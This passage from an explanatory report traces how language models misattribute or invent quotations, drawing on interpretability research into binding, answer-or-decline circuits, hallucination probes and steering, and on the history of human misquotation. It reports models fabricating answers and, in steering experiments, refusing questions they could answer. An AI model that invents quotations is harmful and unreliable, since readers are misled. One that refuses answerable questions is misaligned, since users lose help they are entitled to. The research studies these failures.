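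To test whether the model uses these identifiers, the researchers swapped them between the two pairs. Swapping only the countries' identifiers reduced accuracy on questions about the first person from 99% to 0%, because the model gave the other person's city. Swapping only the names' identifiers had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored the original matches, and accuracy returned to 97%. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

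If two identifiers were too similar, the model could not tell the pairs apart and was right only about half the time. The evidence is weaker for longer attributes, and quotations are usually long. When the researchers transferred identifiers from tasks with one-token answers to the capitals task, accuracy was 71 to 87%. With identifiers from a task about short biographies, where each attribute takes several tokens, accuracy was only 47%, compared with 33% by chance. In one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

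Binding identifiers probably occur in more than one family of models. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found that identifiers appeared when the training data was varied enough, whatever the architecture.

A speaker in a real transcript has more than one attribute. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used passages that gave several facts about a person, such as where Sean came from and where he now lived. In two models with about 8 billion parameters, they found a grid of internal states, with people along one side and kinds of fact along the other. Shifting a state along the grid changed the model's answer in the expected way. With a panel transcript, a confusion between people could attribute Reck's answer to Varden,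 and a confusion between kinds of fact could turn something said about Reck into something Reck said.

### Three ways to find the matching words

Earlier research suggested that models look up a link mainly by its position in the text, such as second in a list of pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this method works for two or three pairs but becomes unreliable in longer lists, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms.

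| Mechanism | What leads the model to the answer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the pair in the list | The pair is in the middle of a long list |
| Lexical | The name or word in the question | The answer comes before that name or word in its pair |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer itself | The word it points to is not in the text |

The lexical mechanism depends on order because attention lets each word draw only on earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can include Tim, but tea comes too late to be included in the state at "Tim". The answer to "Who loves tea?" is the earlier word, so the model has to use a pointer to find it. The same would apply if a report gave a remark before naming its speaker and a user then asked what that person said.

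To separate the mechanisms, the team ran a model on two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The team then copied the model's internal state at the end of the second question, just before it looks up the answer, into the same place in the first run.

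If the copied state meant "the second pair", the model would answer "jam". If it meant "whatever goes with Ann", the model would answer "ale". If it pointed to "pie", the model would answer "pie". Without the change, the model would answer "tea".

All three substitutions occurred. In a small Gemma model given 20 pairs, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last pairs, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour for those in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the right position. A pointer had no effect when its target was missing. After the team replaced "pie" with "cod", a word absent from the first text, the copied state did not make the model answer "cod".

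Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They also wrote a formula that adds the three signals. On one task, the similarity between its predictions and the model's probabilities was 0.95 out of 1. Using position alone gave 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

### A panel with three speakers

Suppose a transcript of a panel discussion has one remark from each of three imaginary speakers, in this order:

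- Varden: "Repairs come before new roads."
- Reck: "Rust has reached the main supports."
- Oldfield: "Libraries need the bus that crosses that bridge."

When a user asks for a quotation from Reck, the model has to choose between "Repairs", "Rust" and "Libraries" as the first word. In a simplified version of the formula, each remark gets a score from the positional signal, and Reck's gets more from the lexical signal because it is linked to the name in the question. The probability of a remark is then e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all three remarks.

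In this example, the positional signal is weak, giving 1.0 to Reck's remark and 0.8 to each of its neighbours. The next table shows the result for three strengths of the lexical signal. All these numbers are made up.

| Lexical signal | Reck's remark | Varden's remark | Oldfield's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 38% | 31% | 31% |

The model tracks position poorly, but it usually picks the right remark when there is a strong lexical signal. Without one, it is more likely to be wrong than right. If it starts the quotation with "Libraries", the most likely continuation is the rest of Oldfield's sentence, and the user gets an accurate quotation under the wrong name. A checker who only searched the transcript for the wording would find it and miss the error.

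A real model should have no trouble with three short remarks. Errors become more likely with more speakers and more text between them. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between pairs, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for most of the first half of the list.

Distance matters partly because models do not seem to keep a lasting record of each link. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested passages in which two objects each had their own colours. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could read an object's own colours only slightly better than the other object's, and that advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The model seems to return to the original statement each time it needs the link, so a quotation late in a long answer may depend on a new search through the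 whole transcript.

### Wrong answers when the right one is still there

A model can hold the right link internally and still give the wrong answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models lines such as "KEY1 = [apple]" and "KEY2 = [banana]", separated by filler, and asked for the value of one key. In the harder settings, most wrong answers were values that belonged to other keys, often because the model favoured a recent value.

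The team then trained a probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, using only cases in which the model had picked the wrong candidate. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe found the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens, it did so 39% of the time. On a task that asked for the first of several values of the same key, the probe was right 35% of the time with 256 tokens and 12% with 512. The right answer was therefore often, but not always, still readable from the final layer.

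Repeating the link helped much more. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers restated the correct link every 128 tokens. Restating did almost nothing in one setting, where a Llama model given 2,048 tokens of filler stopped giving any of the possible values.

The researchers put the correct answer close to the question, so the improvement may partly come from the model copying nearby text. They designed controls that repeated irrelevant or wrong links, but they did not report the results. Still, the experiment suggests that an easy precaution in long transcripts is to repeat the speaker's name before every paragraph of a long speech, not only at the start.

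In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to find and repair such errors without knowing the answer in advance. They gave 16 models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters eight pairs of words followed by random text, then asked for the partner of one word. When a model was wrong, a probe found the right partner about 32% of the time on average, with rates ranging from no better than guessing to 65%. Guessing among the eight would be right 12.5% of the time. The probe's answer usually changed when the researchers changed only the word they asked about, so it was not just picking out the most recent word.

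When the probe and the model disagree, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. A score based on this disagreement separated right from wrong answers better than the model's confidence did. However, it was not clearly better than a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities, which needs no probe.

The team also used steering, or pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction to change its output. They pushed it away from the answer the model had given and towards the one the probe had found. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. The gain was 43 points for Pythia-1.4B, which started at 32%, but less than 1 point for Qwen2.5-14B, which started at 89%. Steering also made some right answers wrong, up to 36% of them in one model.

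Writing the probe's answer into the prompt gave a similar average gain in a separate test of six models, but made the most accurate model slightly worse. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, so a journalist using a commercial chatbot could not use them. The probe did little better than guessing when a later line replaced an earlier link, which might happen in a transcript if a speaker withdraws a remark.

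### Naming the speaker in a novel

Novels provide a more realistic test, because readers often have to work out who is speaking. Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, trained a model to match quotations with characters and tested it on 22 classic English novels containing more than 35,000 quotations. The model named the right speaker for 94.5% of them. The next table compares it with a system based on Llama 3 8B, a text-generating model.

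| How the novel identifies the speaker | New model | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as in "Sarrasine cried" | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| By a pronoun or description, as in "she said" | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Not at all, as in a run of dialogue | 89.3% | 81.8% |

The researchers then compared the model's internal representations of quotations and characters. Accuracy was higher where a quotation's representation was closer to mentions of its true speaker than to mentions of other characters. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. This result is expected if the binding explanation is right, but a correlation does not prove that better separation causes the higher accuracy.

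The new model is an encoder, which reads text in both directions and selects a name instead of writing an answer. It also had a list of each novel's characters. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot would misattribute remarks in a news summary. But they suggest that misattribution is more likely when a pasted interview leaves out the speakers' names and the reader has to infer them from the order of the turns.

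### From the wrong speaker to the wrong words

In nearly all these binding experiments, the wrong answer was a real item that belonged to something else. They can therefore explain how a model attributes Oldfield's words to Reck, but not how it writes a sentence that nobody on the panel said. Knowledge overshadowing has the same limit. Among the published cases, the best candidate for a binding error is Meredith Broussard's quotation, which had the right words and speaker but the wrong source. Vandermeersch's *Journalism 2050* quotations are poor candidates because they don't seem to have come from any real statement.

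Research on factual recall suggests how a name alone can make a false quotation sound in character. It does not explain why the model supplies a quotation when it could decline, a decision that involves other internal activity.

Most of the models in these experiments are also far smaller than the leading chatbots, and most of the answers are single words. Qwen2.5-14B got 98% of the questions right, so Ravulapalli and colleagues could not measure the probe's accuracy on its errors. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that newer frontier models can do a binding task that the models it examined internally could not, and suggests that the newer models may have developed more sophisticated mechanisms. Larger models may still confuse speakers in a two-hour hearing, but experiments with short lists cannot show how often.

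A direct test would give a model real transcripts with many speakers and ask it for one quotation from each speaker. Researchers would count how many wrong quotations were another speaker's exact words and how many appeared nowhere in the transcript. They could then move the speakers' names from before the remarks to after them and see whether the model attributed remarks to the wrong speaker more often.

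## Inside the model: how it comes to answer or decline

A model that has none of Maren Oldfield's words to quote could say so, and chatbots do decline many questions they cannot answer. Researchers have looked inside several models for the activity that leads them to answer or decline. They disagree about whether a chatbot declines unless it recognises the subject of the question, or answers unless something stops it.

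### Signals for a familiar name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. This tool rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. A single feature often corresponds to an idea people can recognise.

The team asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored every feature by its activity on the last token of the name:

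separation score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. A known-entity feature was active for Michael Jordan, LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. An unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan", the made-up player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men".

These features affect whether the chatbot version of the model declines to answer. When the team strengthened the unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could even decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it led the model to invent a baseball career and a date of birth for Wilson Brown. The features also changed how strongly later layers attended to the name. According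 to Geva and colleagues, a model reads out a fact at this step.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the same decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial chatbot. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an online post, describes their finding as a circuit in which known-entity features suppress a default refusal. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the text is formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of such a person. For Michael Jordan, known-entity features inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

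The researchers tested this by changing the activity directly. When they switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, choosing chess on one attempt. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word suggesting uncertainty.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, whereas a similar change in Gemma produced refusals. The changes in Claude also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. The evidence that declining is the default comes mainly from Claude, where the chat format alone activated the "can't answer" features. That default seems to come from post-training. Without the chat format, the same model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

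### The wrong paper by the right sort of author

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a mistake much like a false quotation when the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper.

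Some of the known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently answered before because it recognised the name, even though it could not recall a paper. The post on Gemma describes a related case, in which the model recognises a subject but has false information about it. In Arabic, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai instead of Paris, and steering its recognition features still works on that wrong answer.

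If a user asks what Oldfield said about library closures, her name could activate the known-entity features in the same way, and these would suppress the refusal. The model would then have to begin an answer from its associations with her name. It would need a separate signal for whether it can recall the remark itself. The recall tests raised the suspicion that fame increases false quotations by making a model less likely to decline, and this process would be a mechanism for that.

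A weak signal of the second kind may exist. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that a small Gemma chatbot tried to answer and found a feature whose activity differed before right and wrong answers. The feature is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown things. Its AUC was 0.73, which means it correctly ranks a random pair of one right and one wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

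A request for a news story, by contrast, contains no question about Oldfield for the model to decline. The model doesn't have to produce her words until several sentences into the story, after it writes "who said". These experiments examined how a model begins its answer to a direct question, so they do not show whether the "can't answer" features become active again when the model reaches the quotation.

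### A late brake on an early push

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how close a model comes to declining before it writes anything. A model gives each possible next token a score, which it then converts into a probability. The team sorted the tokens into those that begin a refusal, such as the start of "Don't know", and all the rest. They defined

margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins a refusal

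On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning that the most likely opening for an answer was about 26 times as probable as the most likely opening for a refusal. In 97.6% of cases, the models answered when the margin was positive and declined when it was negative.

The team tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that didn't contain the answer. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models' internal states reflected whether an answer was available. Even so, the margin favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

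To find which parts of the network produce the margin, the team attached an adjustable gate to every feed-forward block and every attention head (a unit that copies information between tokens). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open and, separately, toward closed. The parts whose gates resisted the push were the ones that mattered for the margin. They made up 2.0% to 11.8% of the parts in each model, with a median of 5.2%.

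The parts of the model that favour answering tend to come in earlier layers. The push towards answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model correctly declined or wrongly answered. It then fell sharply when the model declined, but when the model answered, it kept rising for a while and later dropped too little to tip the model towards declining.

Strengthening the parts of the model that favour declining by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions it answered from about 30% to 20% in the test set. It also raised the share of answerable questions it refused from 32% to 41.5%. Even strengthening those parts a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

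The labels "answer" and "decline" simplify what these parts do. When the researchers removed the parts that favour answering, far more refusals turned into answers than answers into refusals, and the margin became worse at separating the two kinds of question. The early parts must therefore carry information about whether an answer is available, as well as pushing the model towards answering. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model's internal representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from its tendency to decline.

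Nguyen and colleagues also tested answerable questions, but they explain unsupported answers only for questions with no available answer. A request for Reck's remarks from a transcript in which he never speaks would be one such question. Their account does not cover wrong answers to a request for Varden's real remark about the bridge, which exists even if the model never memorised it. Many requests for quotations are probably of this second kind.

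### Models that answer by default

Kazei (2026) argues in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that at least one small model works in the opposite way to Claude. He asked Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model, 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema.

| Type of question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact from before the training data ended | 89 | 54 | 0 |
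| Obscure fact from before the training data ended | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Fact from after the training data ended | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen3 never declined a question about an obscure fact, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. All its refusals came in the last group, where nearly all the questions mention a year, and almost all the refusals began with a remark about the model's knowledge cutoff. The date in the question seems to have triggered the refusals, rather than any sign that the model lacked the fact.

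Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder to search 32,768 features of Qwen3. He found one that produced the usual opening of a refusal, but none that marked an invented answer. He proposes that the model attempts an answer by default, and that this attempt produces an invention when the fact is missing. The failed search supports this only modestly, because the autoencoder captured about half of the variation in the model's internal states.

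Meta's Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and declined 97.5% of the questions about recent facts that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training explains the difference. Meta's training included a stage that taught Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and he found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. But Ferrando and colleagues point out that Google's report on Gemma 2 also mentions training data that encourages refusals. The amount or type of this data may matter more than whether a developer used any.

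Both accounts could be right about different models. In these accounts, "default" can mean either how often a model declines or what it does when no internal signal favours either outcome. Llama's high refusal rate is weak evidence about the second. The early layers in the commit-abstain study don't settle it either, because an early push towards answering may not be what remains when the other signals are gone.

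A better test would remove the known-entity and unknown-entity signals from the same model at once. Whether the model then declined or answered would show its default. Kazei proposes changing the post-training while keeping the model family fixed, to show whether post-training sets the default. The questions should leave out dates, since a date alone can trigger a refusal. To cover quotations, researchers could ask the model for the words of famous, obscure and made-up speakers, and check whether the known-entity features are active when it invents a remark.

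### Flagging inventions as they appear

If a model's internal activity differs when it invents something, software could watch for the difference and warn the user. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to do this while a model writes. Their simplest probe reads the internal state h at each token and computes

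p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A high p means that the token probably belongs to an invented name, date or citation.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The probe's AUC rose to 0.90 when the team also made small adjustments to the model. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activity the model already produces. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but those trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones.

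The training labels contain errors. Claude 4 Sonnet assigned the labels by searching the web and judging whether each detail had support. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues labelled people, organisations, places, dates and citations, but not quotations. They chose items with a clear beginning and end, which a probe can flag immediately. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same choice, since checking an assertion usually means waiting for the whole sentence. Quotations should also suit this method, because quotation marks show exactly where each one begins and ends.

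Quotations would be harder to label, though. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as invented when the search found too little information, and by that rule a real remark from an unrecorded council meeting would count as invented. The error may also be harder to locate. In a wrong date, the signal can be in the last two digits, but "Closing a library costs a town more than it saves" contains no wrong word and is false only as a report of what Oldfield said.

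Even a good detector can remove more real quotations than false ones if most of the quotations are real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 quotations are invented, and a hypothetical detector catches 80% of the inventions and wrongly flags 15% of the real quotations. It would flag 80 inventions and 135 real quotations. These warnings would be very useful to an editor who checked all 215 flagged quotations, but software that deleted every flagged quotation would lose the 135 real ones.

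### Detectors built on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can also show what a detector is responding to. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) selected 100 features of Gemma 2 9B that raise the probability of a wrong answer and lower that of the right one. Some match particular mistakes, such as one that was active when the model confused people in the same field, like Tesla and Edison, and another that was active when it replaced a date with 1993. Confusing two people could also produce a misattributed quotation, but the researchers tested the model on facts rather than quotations.

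Their detector had an AUC of 0.93 on questions from the set it was trained on and 0.80 on a different set, TriviaQA. An earlier detector, HaloScope, scored 0.84 and 0.79 on the same two tests, so most of the new method's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar questions. The researchers tested only one model.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGLens, a detector for answers based on supplied documents. With Llama 2 7B, its AUC was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.88 on another. Its performance on new data depended heavily on the training set. In a separate comparison, a version trained on varied tasks scored 0.80 and 0.76 on two narrower, unfamiliar sets. A version trained on one of those narrower sets scored 0.53 on the varied tasks, hardly better than chance.

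Xiong and colleagues then used the warnings to make the model revise 450 of its answers. Even when the warning pointed to the suspicious words, the model failed to fix most of the faulty answers. The share of answers with unsupported content fell from 44% to 39%, as judged by a larger Llama model. Two people who checked 45 of the answers found a larger drop, from 32 to 25.

For exact quotations from a transcript, such as those Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT for, a text search is simpler and more reliable than a detector like RAGLens. RAGLens would be more useful when a model attributes an opinion to someone in indirect speech, because there are no exact words to search for.

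### A probe has to beat the question

A high score does not prove that a probe detects what a model can recall. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) notes that a model's internal state encodes the meaning of the question as well as information about the coming answer. A probe could therefore do well just by learning which questions are hard. In Kazei's tests, a classifier given only a question's wording could tell about 95% of the time whether the question concerned events after the training data ended, mostly from the year.

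Kazei therefore trained several classifiers on the questions alone and counted only a probe's improvement over the best of them. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the internal state added 2.4 percentage points on his own questions, which is within the noise, 4.4 on PopQA and 9.6 on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.2 3B, it added 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA.

When Kazei trained Llama's probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always giving the more common label. The probes for Qwen3 and Gemma lost all of theirs, so a developer cannot assume that a probe that works on one model will work on another.

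A probe trained to separate real quotations from invented ones could rely on the speaker's identity. If the real quotations came from presidents and the invented ones from town councillors, the probe could get nearly every case right by distinguishing presidents from councillors, and a classifier given only the names would do just as well. A fair test would use real and invented remarks from the same people on the same subjects.

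The long-answer probes are less exposed to this problem, because a single answer contains both true and invented details and a probe cannot use the question to tell them apart. They may still learn what invented names and citations tend to look like. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect errors in text written by other models, and suggest that it captures general patterns of hallucination. If so, part of what it detects may be in the text itself, and a classifier trained on the text alone would show how much.

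### Steering towards refusal

Steering acts on the model's decision to answer or decline before an error appears. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's internal state towards refusal just before the first token of the answer. He tried this on 30 questions the model normally got wrong and 30 it normally got right. He expressed the size of the push as a multiple of the state's average size.

| Size of push | Wrong answers that became refusals | Right answers that stayed right |
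|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 30% | 53% |

At 0.9, the push stopped 30% of the wrong answers but also eliminated 43% of the right ones. Most of those right answers were replaced by wrong answers rather than refusals. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few questions, but the push clearly did more harm than good for this model.

With the push at 0.9, 97% of the responses to questions in the first group began like a refusal, but most then gave an answer anyway. A model steered this way might write that it has no record of Oldfield's exact words and then quote her. Kazei got about the same rate of completed refusals by writing the opening for the model, without changing its internal state.

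Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. Kazei turned 40% of its wrong answers into refusals with a push slightly smaller than the state itself, and 87% with a far larger one. Pushes of the smaller sizes in random directions produced refusals in only 3 to 20% of cases, so the direction mattered. Ferrando and colleagues got Gemma to refuse nearly 100% of the time, but on questions about unknown entities, where it had few right answers to lose. The refusal they induced about LeBron James's birthplace shows that steering is also likely to suppress right answers about people the model knows. A steered model might withhold a line from a famous speech that it could have reproduced exactly.

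### Using the signals to choose and to train

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a question is answerable, without changing the model's activity. The network's input is the contributions of 16 to 64 parts of the commit-abstain circuit. If the prediction falls below a set threshold, the system declines to answer.

Across the ten models, this policy chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins. A network of the same kind that read an equal number of randomly chosen parts did no better than the margins, so the choice of parts matters. But the best rival detector averaged about 79%, so the circuit's advantage over existing methods is fairly small.

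Unlike steering, the policy reduced needless refusals, from 32% to 12.7% of answerable questions. It probably reduced invented answers much less. If half the test questions were unanswerable, as the published averages imply, the share of those that the system answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. For someone worried about false quotations, this smaller drop matters more than the 12.2 points. A developer could set a stricter threshold, but needless refusals would then fall by less.

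The policy also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. Like the margin, it evaluates a question before the answer begins, so it would not catch a quotation that appears halfway through a news story.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used probes to train the model Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. A second pair scores the retractions and corrections, and those scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Using probes made each reward about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model whose judgments the probes imitate.

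The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors before any fixes. Retracting or correcting errors contributed another 13, and inserting those fixes as the model wrote contributed 35, apparently because the rest of the answer then contained fewer errors. The system also generated 32 versions of each fix and kept the one the probes rated best. Even without the training, the same monitoring and inserted fixes reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit depends on running the probes whenever the model writes.

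Training did not lower the model's scores on standard benchmarks, but those scores would not necessarily show whether it had retracted true statements by mistake, which is the main concern here. The questions came from the set that Obeso and colleagues built for names, dates and citations, and the study did not examine quotations separately.

### Why a warning does not supply the words

If a probe correctly flags the sentence attributed to Oldfield as invented, it rules out only one of millions of possible wordings. Its score doesn't show what she did say, or whether she said anything about the library.

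Kazei's experiments suggest that when a model refuses to answer, it usually could not have answered correctly. When he pushed Qwen3 away from refusing, 77% of the refusals became wrong answers. Pushing it along the direction that best separated right from wrong answers did not reliably correct its mistakes. The model can always refuse, because that takes only a familiar opening, but it cannot answer correctly without the particular fact.

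This is harder than repairing binding errors, where the right word was in the prompt and a probe only had to pick it from a short list. There is no such list when the model quotes from parametric memory. A second attempt might produce Oldfield's remark if the model has memorised it. Otherwise, asking the model to correct the quotation may lead it to invent another, which will be rewarded if the probe misses it. Retracting a quotation is therefore safer than correcting it. The model can delete the sentence, or report Oldfield's general position without quotation marks if it has good grounds for that, but it needs a document containing her actual words to print them.

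## How people misquote and how far the comparison holds

People misquoted each other long before chatbots existed. Historians of quotations have traced many sayings back through old newspapers, books and letters, and psychologists have tested how well people remember what someone said and who said it. As a remark passes from person to person, its wording or its supposed speaker can change. This is called quote drift. Some of the resulting misquotations closely resemble language models' errors. That could be because similar conditions produce similar errors, or because models have learned people's misquotations from their training text.

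### A joke that kept changing speakers

People have attributed the saying "lies, damned lies, and statistics" to more than half a dozen different authors. The table shows some of the dated uses listed in the University of York's *Lies, Damned Lies and Statistics*.

| Date | Where it appeared | The three classes | Who got the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1885 | The journal *Nature* | Simple liars, damned liars and experts | A lawyer who had become a judge |
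| June 1891 | A letter to the *National Observer* | A fib, a downright lie and statistics | Nobody |
| October 1891 | The *Bristol Mercury* | Fibs, lies and statistics | Charles Dilke, a politician |
| June 1892 | Reports of a speech by Arthur Balfour, a future prime minister | Lies, damned lies and statistics | "An old saying" |
| 1894 | A book by Price Collier | The same | Walter Bagehot, a writer on economics and politics |
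| July 1895 | A letter to *The Times* | The same | Benjamin Disraeli, a former prime minister |
| 1904 | Mark Twain's autobiography, as he dictated it | The same | Disraeli |

The joke was originally about expert witnesses in court. In January 1892 the statistician Robert Giffen said people had recently adapted an old joke about scientific experts to attack statistics. In *You can quote them*, Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, finds the earliest use of the exact modern wording in a Leeds newspaper's report of Balfour's speech. He adds that the researcher Stephen Goranson thinks Dilke may have invented the statistics version. Two of the four earliest examples credit Dilke, and a third appeared in a magazine he owned. But the letter to the *National Observer* appeared four months before the reports about Dilke, and its writer was already repeating someone else's joke.

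Disraeli had been dead for 14 years when the letter to *The Times* attributed the saying to him. Its writer, using Disraeli's title, said only "I think Lord Beaconsfield said" it. Within a month, a *New York Times* editorial called it a saying "credited to Lord Beaconsfield". Nobody knows whether the editorial relied on the letter, but the editorial's readers would not have known that the attribution might be one man's guess.

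Twain called the line "the remark attributed to Disraeli". *Truth, Damn Truth, and Statistics* suggests that he got it from an 1895 address at Saratoga Springs. The published version of that address credits only "the Wise Statesman", so if Twain took the line from it, he must have got the name Disraeli elsewhere. Many people now credit the line to Twain, although he never claimed it. Lohr (2023), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics Misquotations*, cites Peter Lee's finding that most people who used the phrase in the 19th century called it well known.

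### Why famous names attract other people's lines

Nigel Rees, who edits books of quotations, coined the term "Churchillian drift" for the way people credit Winston Churchill with other people's lines. Writers now use it for other famous people too, and Shapiro calls such people "quotation magnets".

One of Shapiro's examples is "offensive impertinence, up with which I will not put", a retort to a pedant who objected to a sentence ending in a preposition. *The Strand Magazine* attributed it to an unnamed government official in 1942. A well-known guide to plain English credited Churchill in 1948, and most people now do the same.

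Experts who agree that a quotation is misattributed can still disagree about where it came from. In a famous exchange, Nancy Astor tells Churchill that if he were her husband she would poison his coffee, and he replies that if she were his wife he would drink it. Langworth, in *Churchillian (or Yogi Berra) Drift*, thinks Churchill's friend F. E. Smith most likely said it. Shapiro points to a version in a Colorado newspaper from 1899, between an annoyed woman and a man smoking a cigar. Both may be right, since Smith could have repeated an old joke.

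Fame alone does not seem to be enough to attract misattributed quotations. Langworth reprints an argument by Manfred Weidhorn, a professor who collects aphorisms, that people credit good lines to someone already known for them. Weidhorn adds that the occasion matters, because Churchill used some of his best-known sayings early in his career and nobody noticed until he repeated them during the war. In MPR News' *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)* (2017), Garson O'Toole, who investigates quotations, offers another reason, which is that an audience is ready to laugh if a speaker announces a line as Twain's.

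The person credited with a saying also depends on the audience. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?* gives two examples from the writer Ralph Keyes. Americans credit "Winning isn't everything, it's the only thing" to the football coach Vince Lombardi, while the British credit it to the soccer manager Bill Shankly. Americans credit "Golf is a good walk spoiled" to Mark Twain, while Germans credit it to the author Kurt Tucholsky.

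In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described a related pattern in science, in which an eminent researcher tends to get more credit than an obscure one for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. Churchillian drift goes further, since the famous person may have had no part in the remark.

Even a small preference for the famous name can have a large effect over many retellings. Suppose that one in ten people who repeat a remark by Reck, the imaginary city engineer, credit it to Varden, the imaginary mayor, and that nobody makes the opposite mistake. After seven retellings, the chance that Reck is still credited is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If people made both mistakes equally often, the two names would eventually share the credit about evenly, so carelessness without a bias would not favour the famous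 name.

### Ten ways to a misquotation

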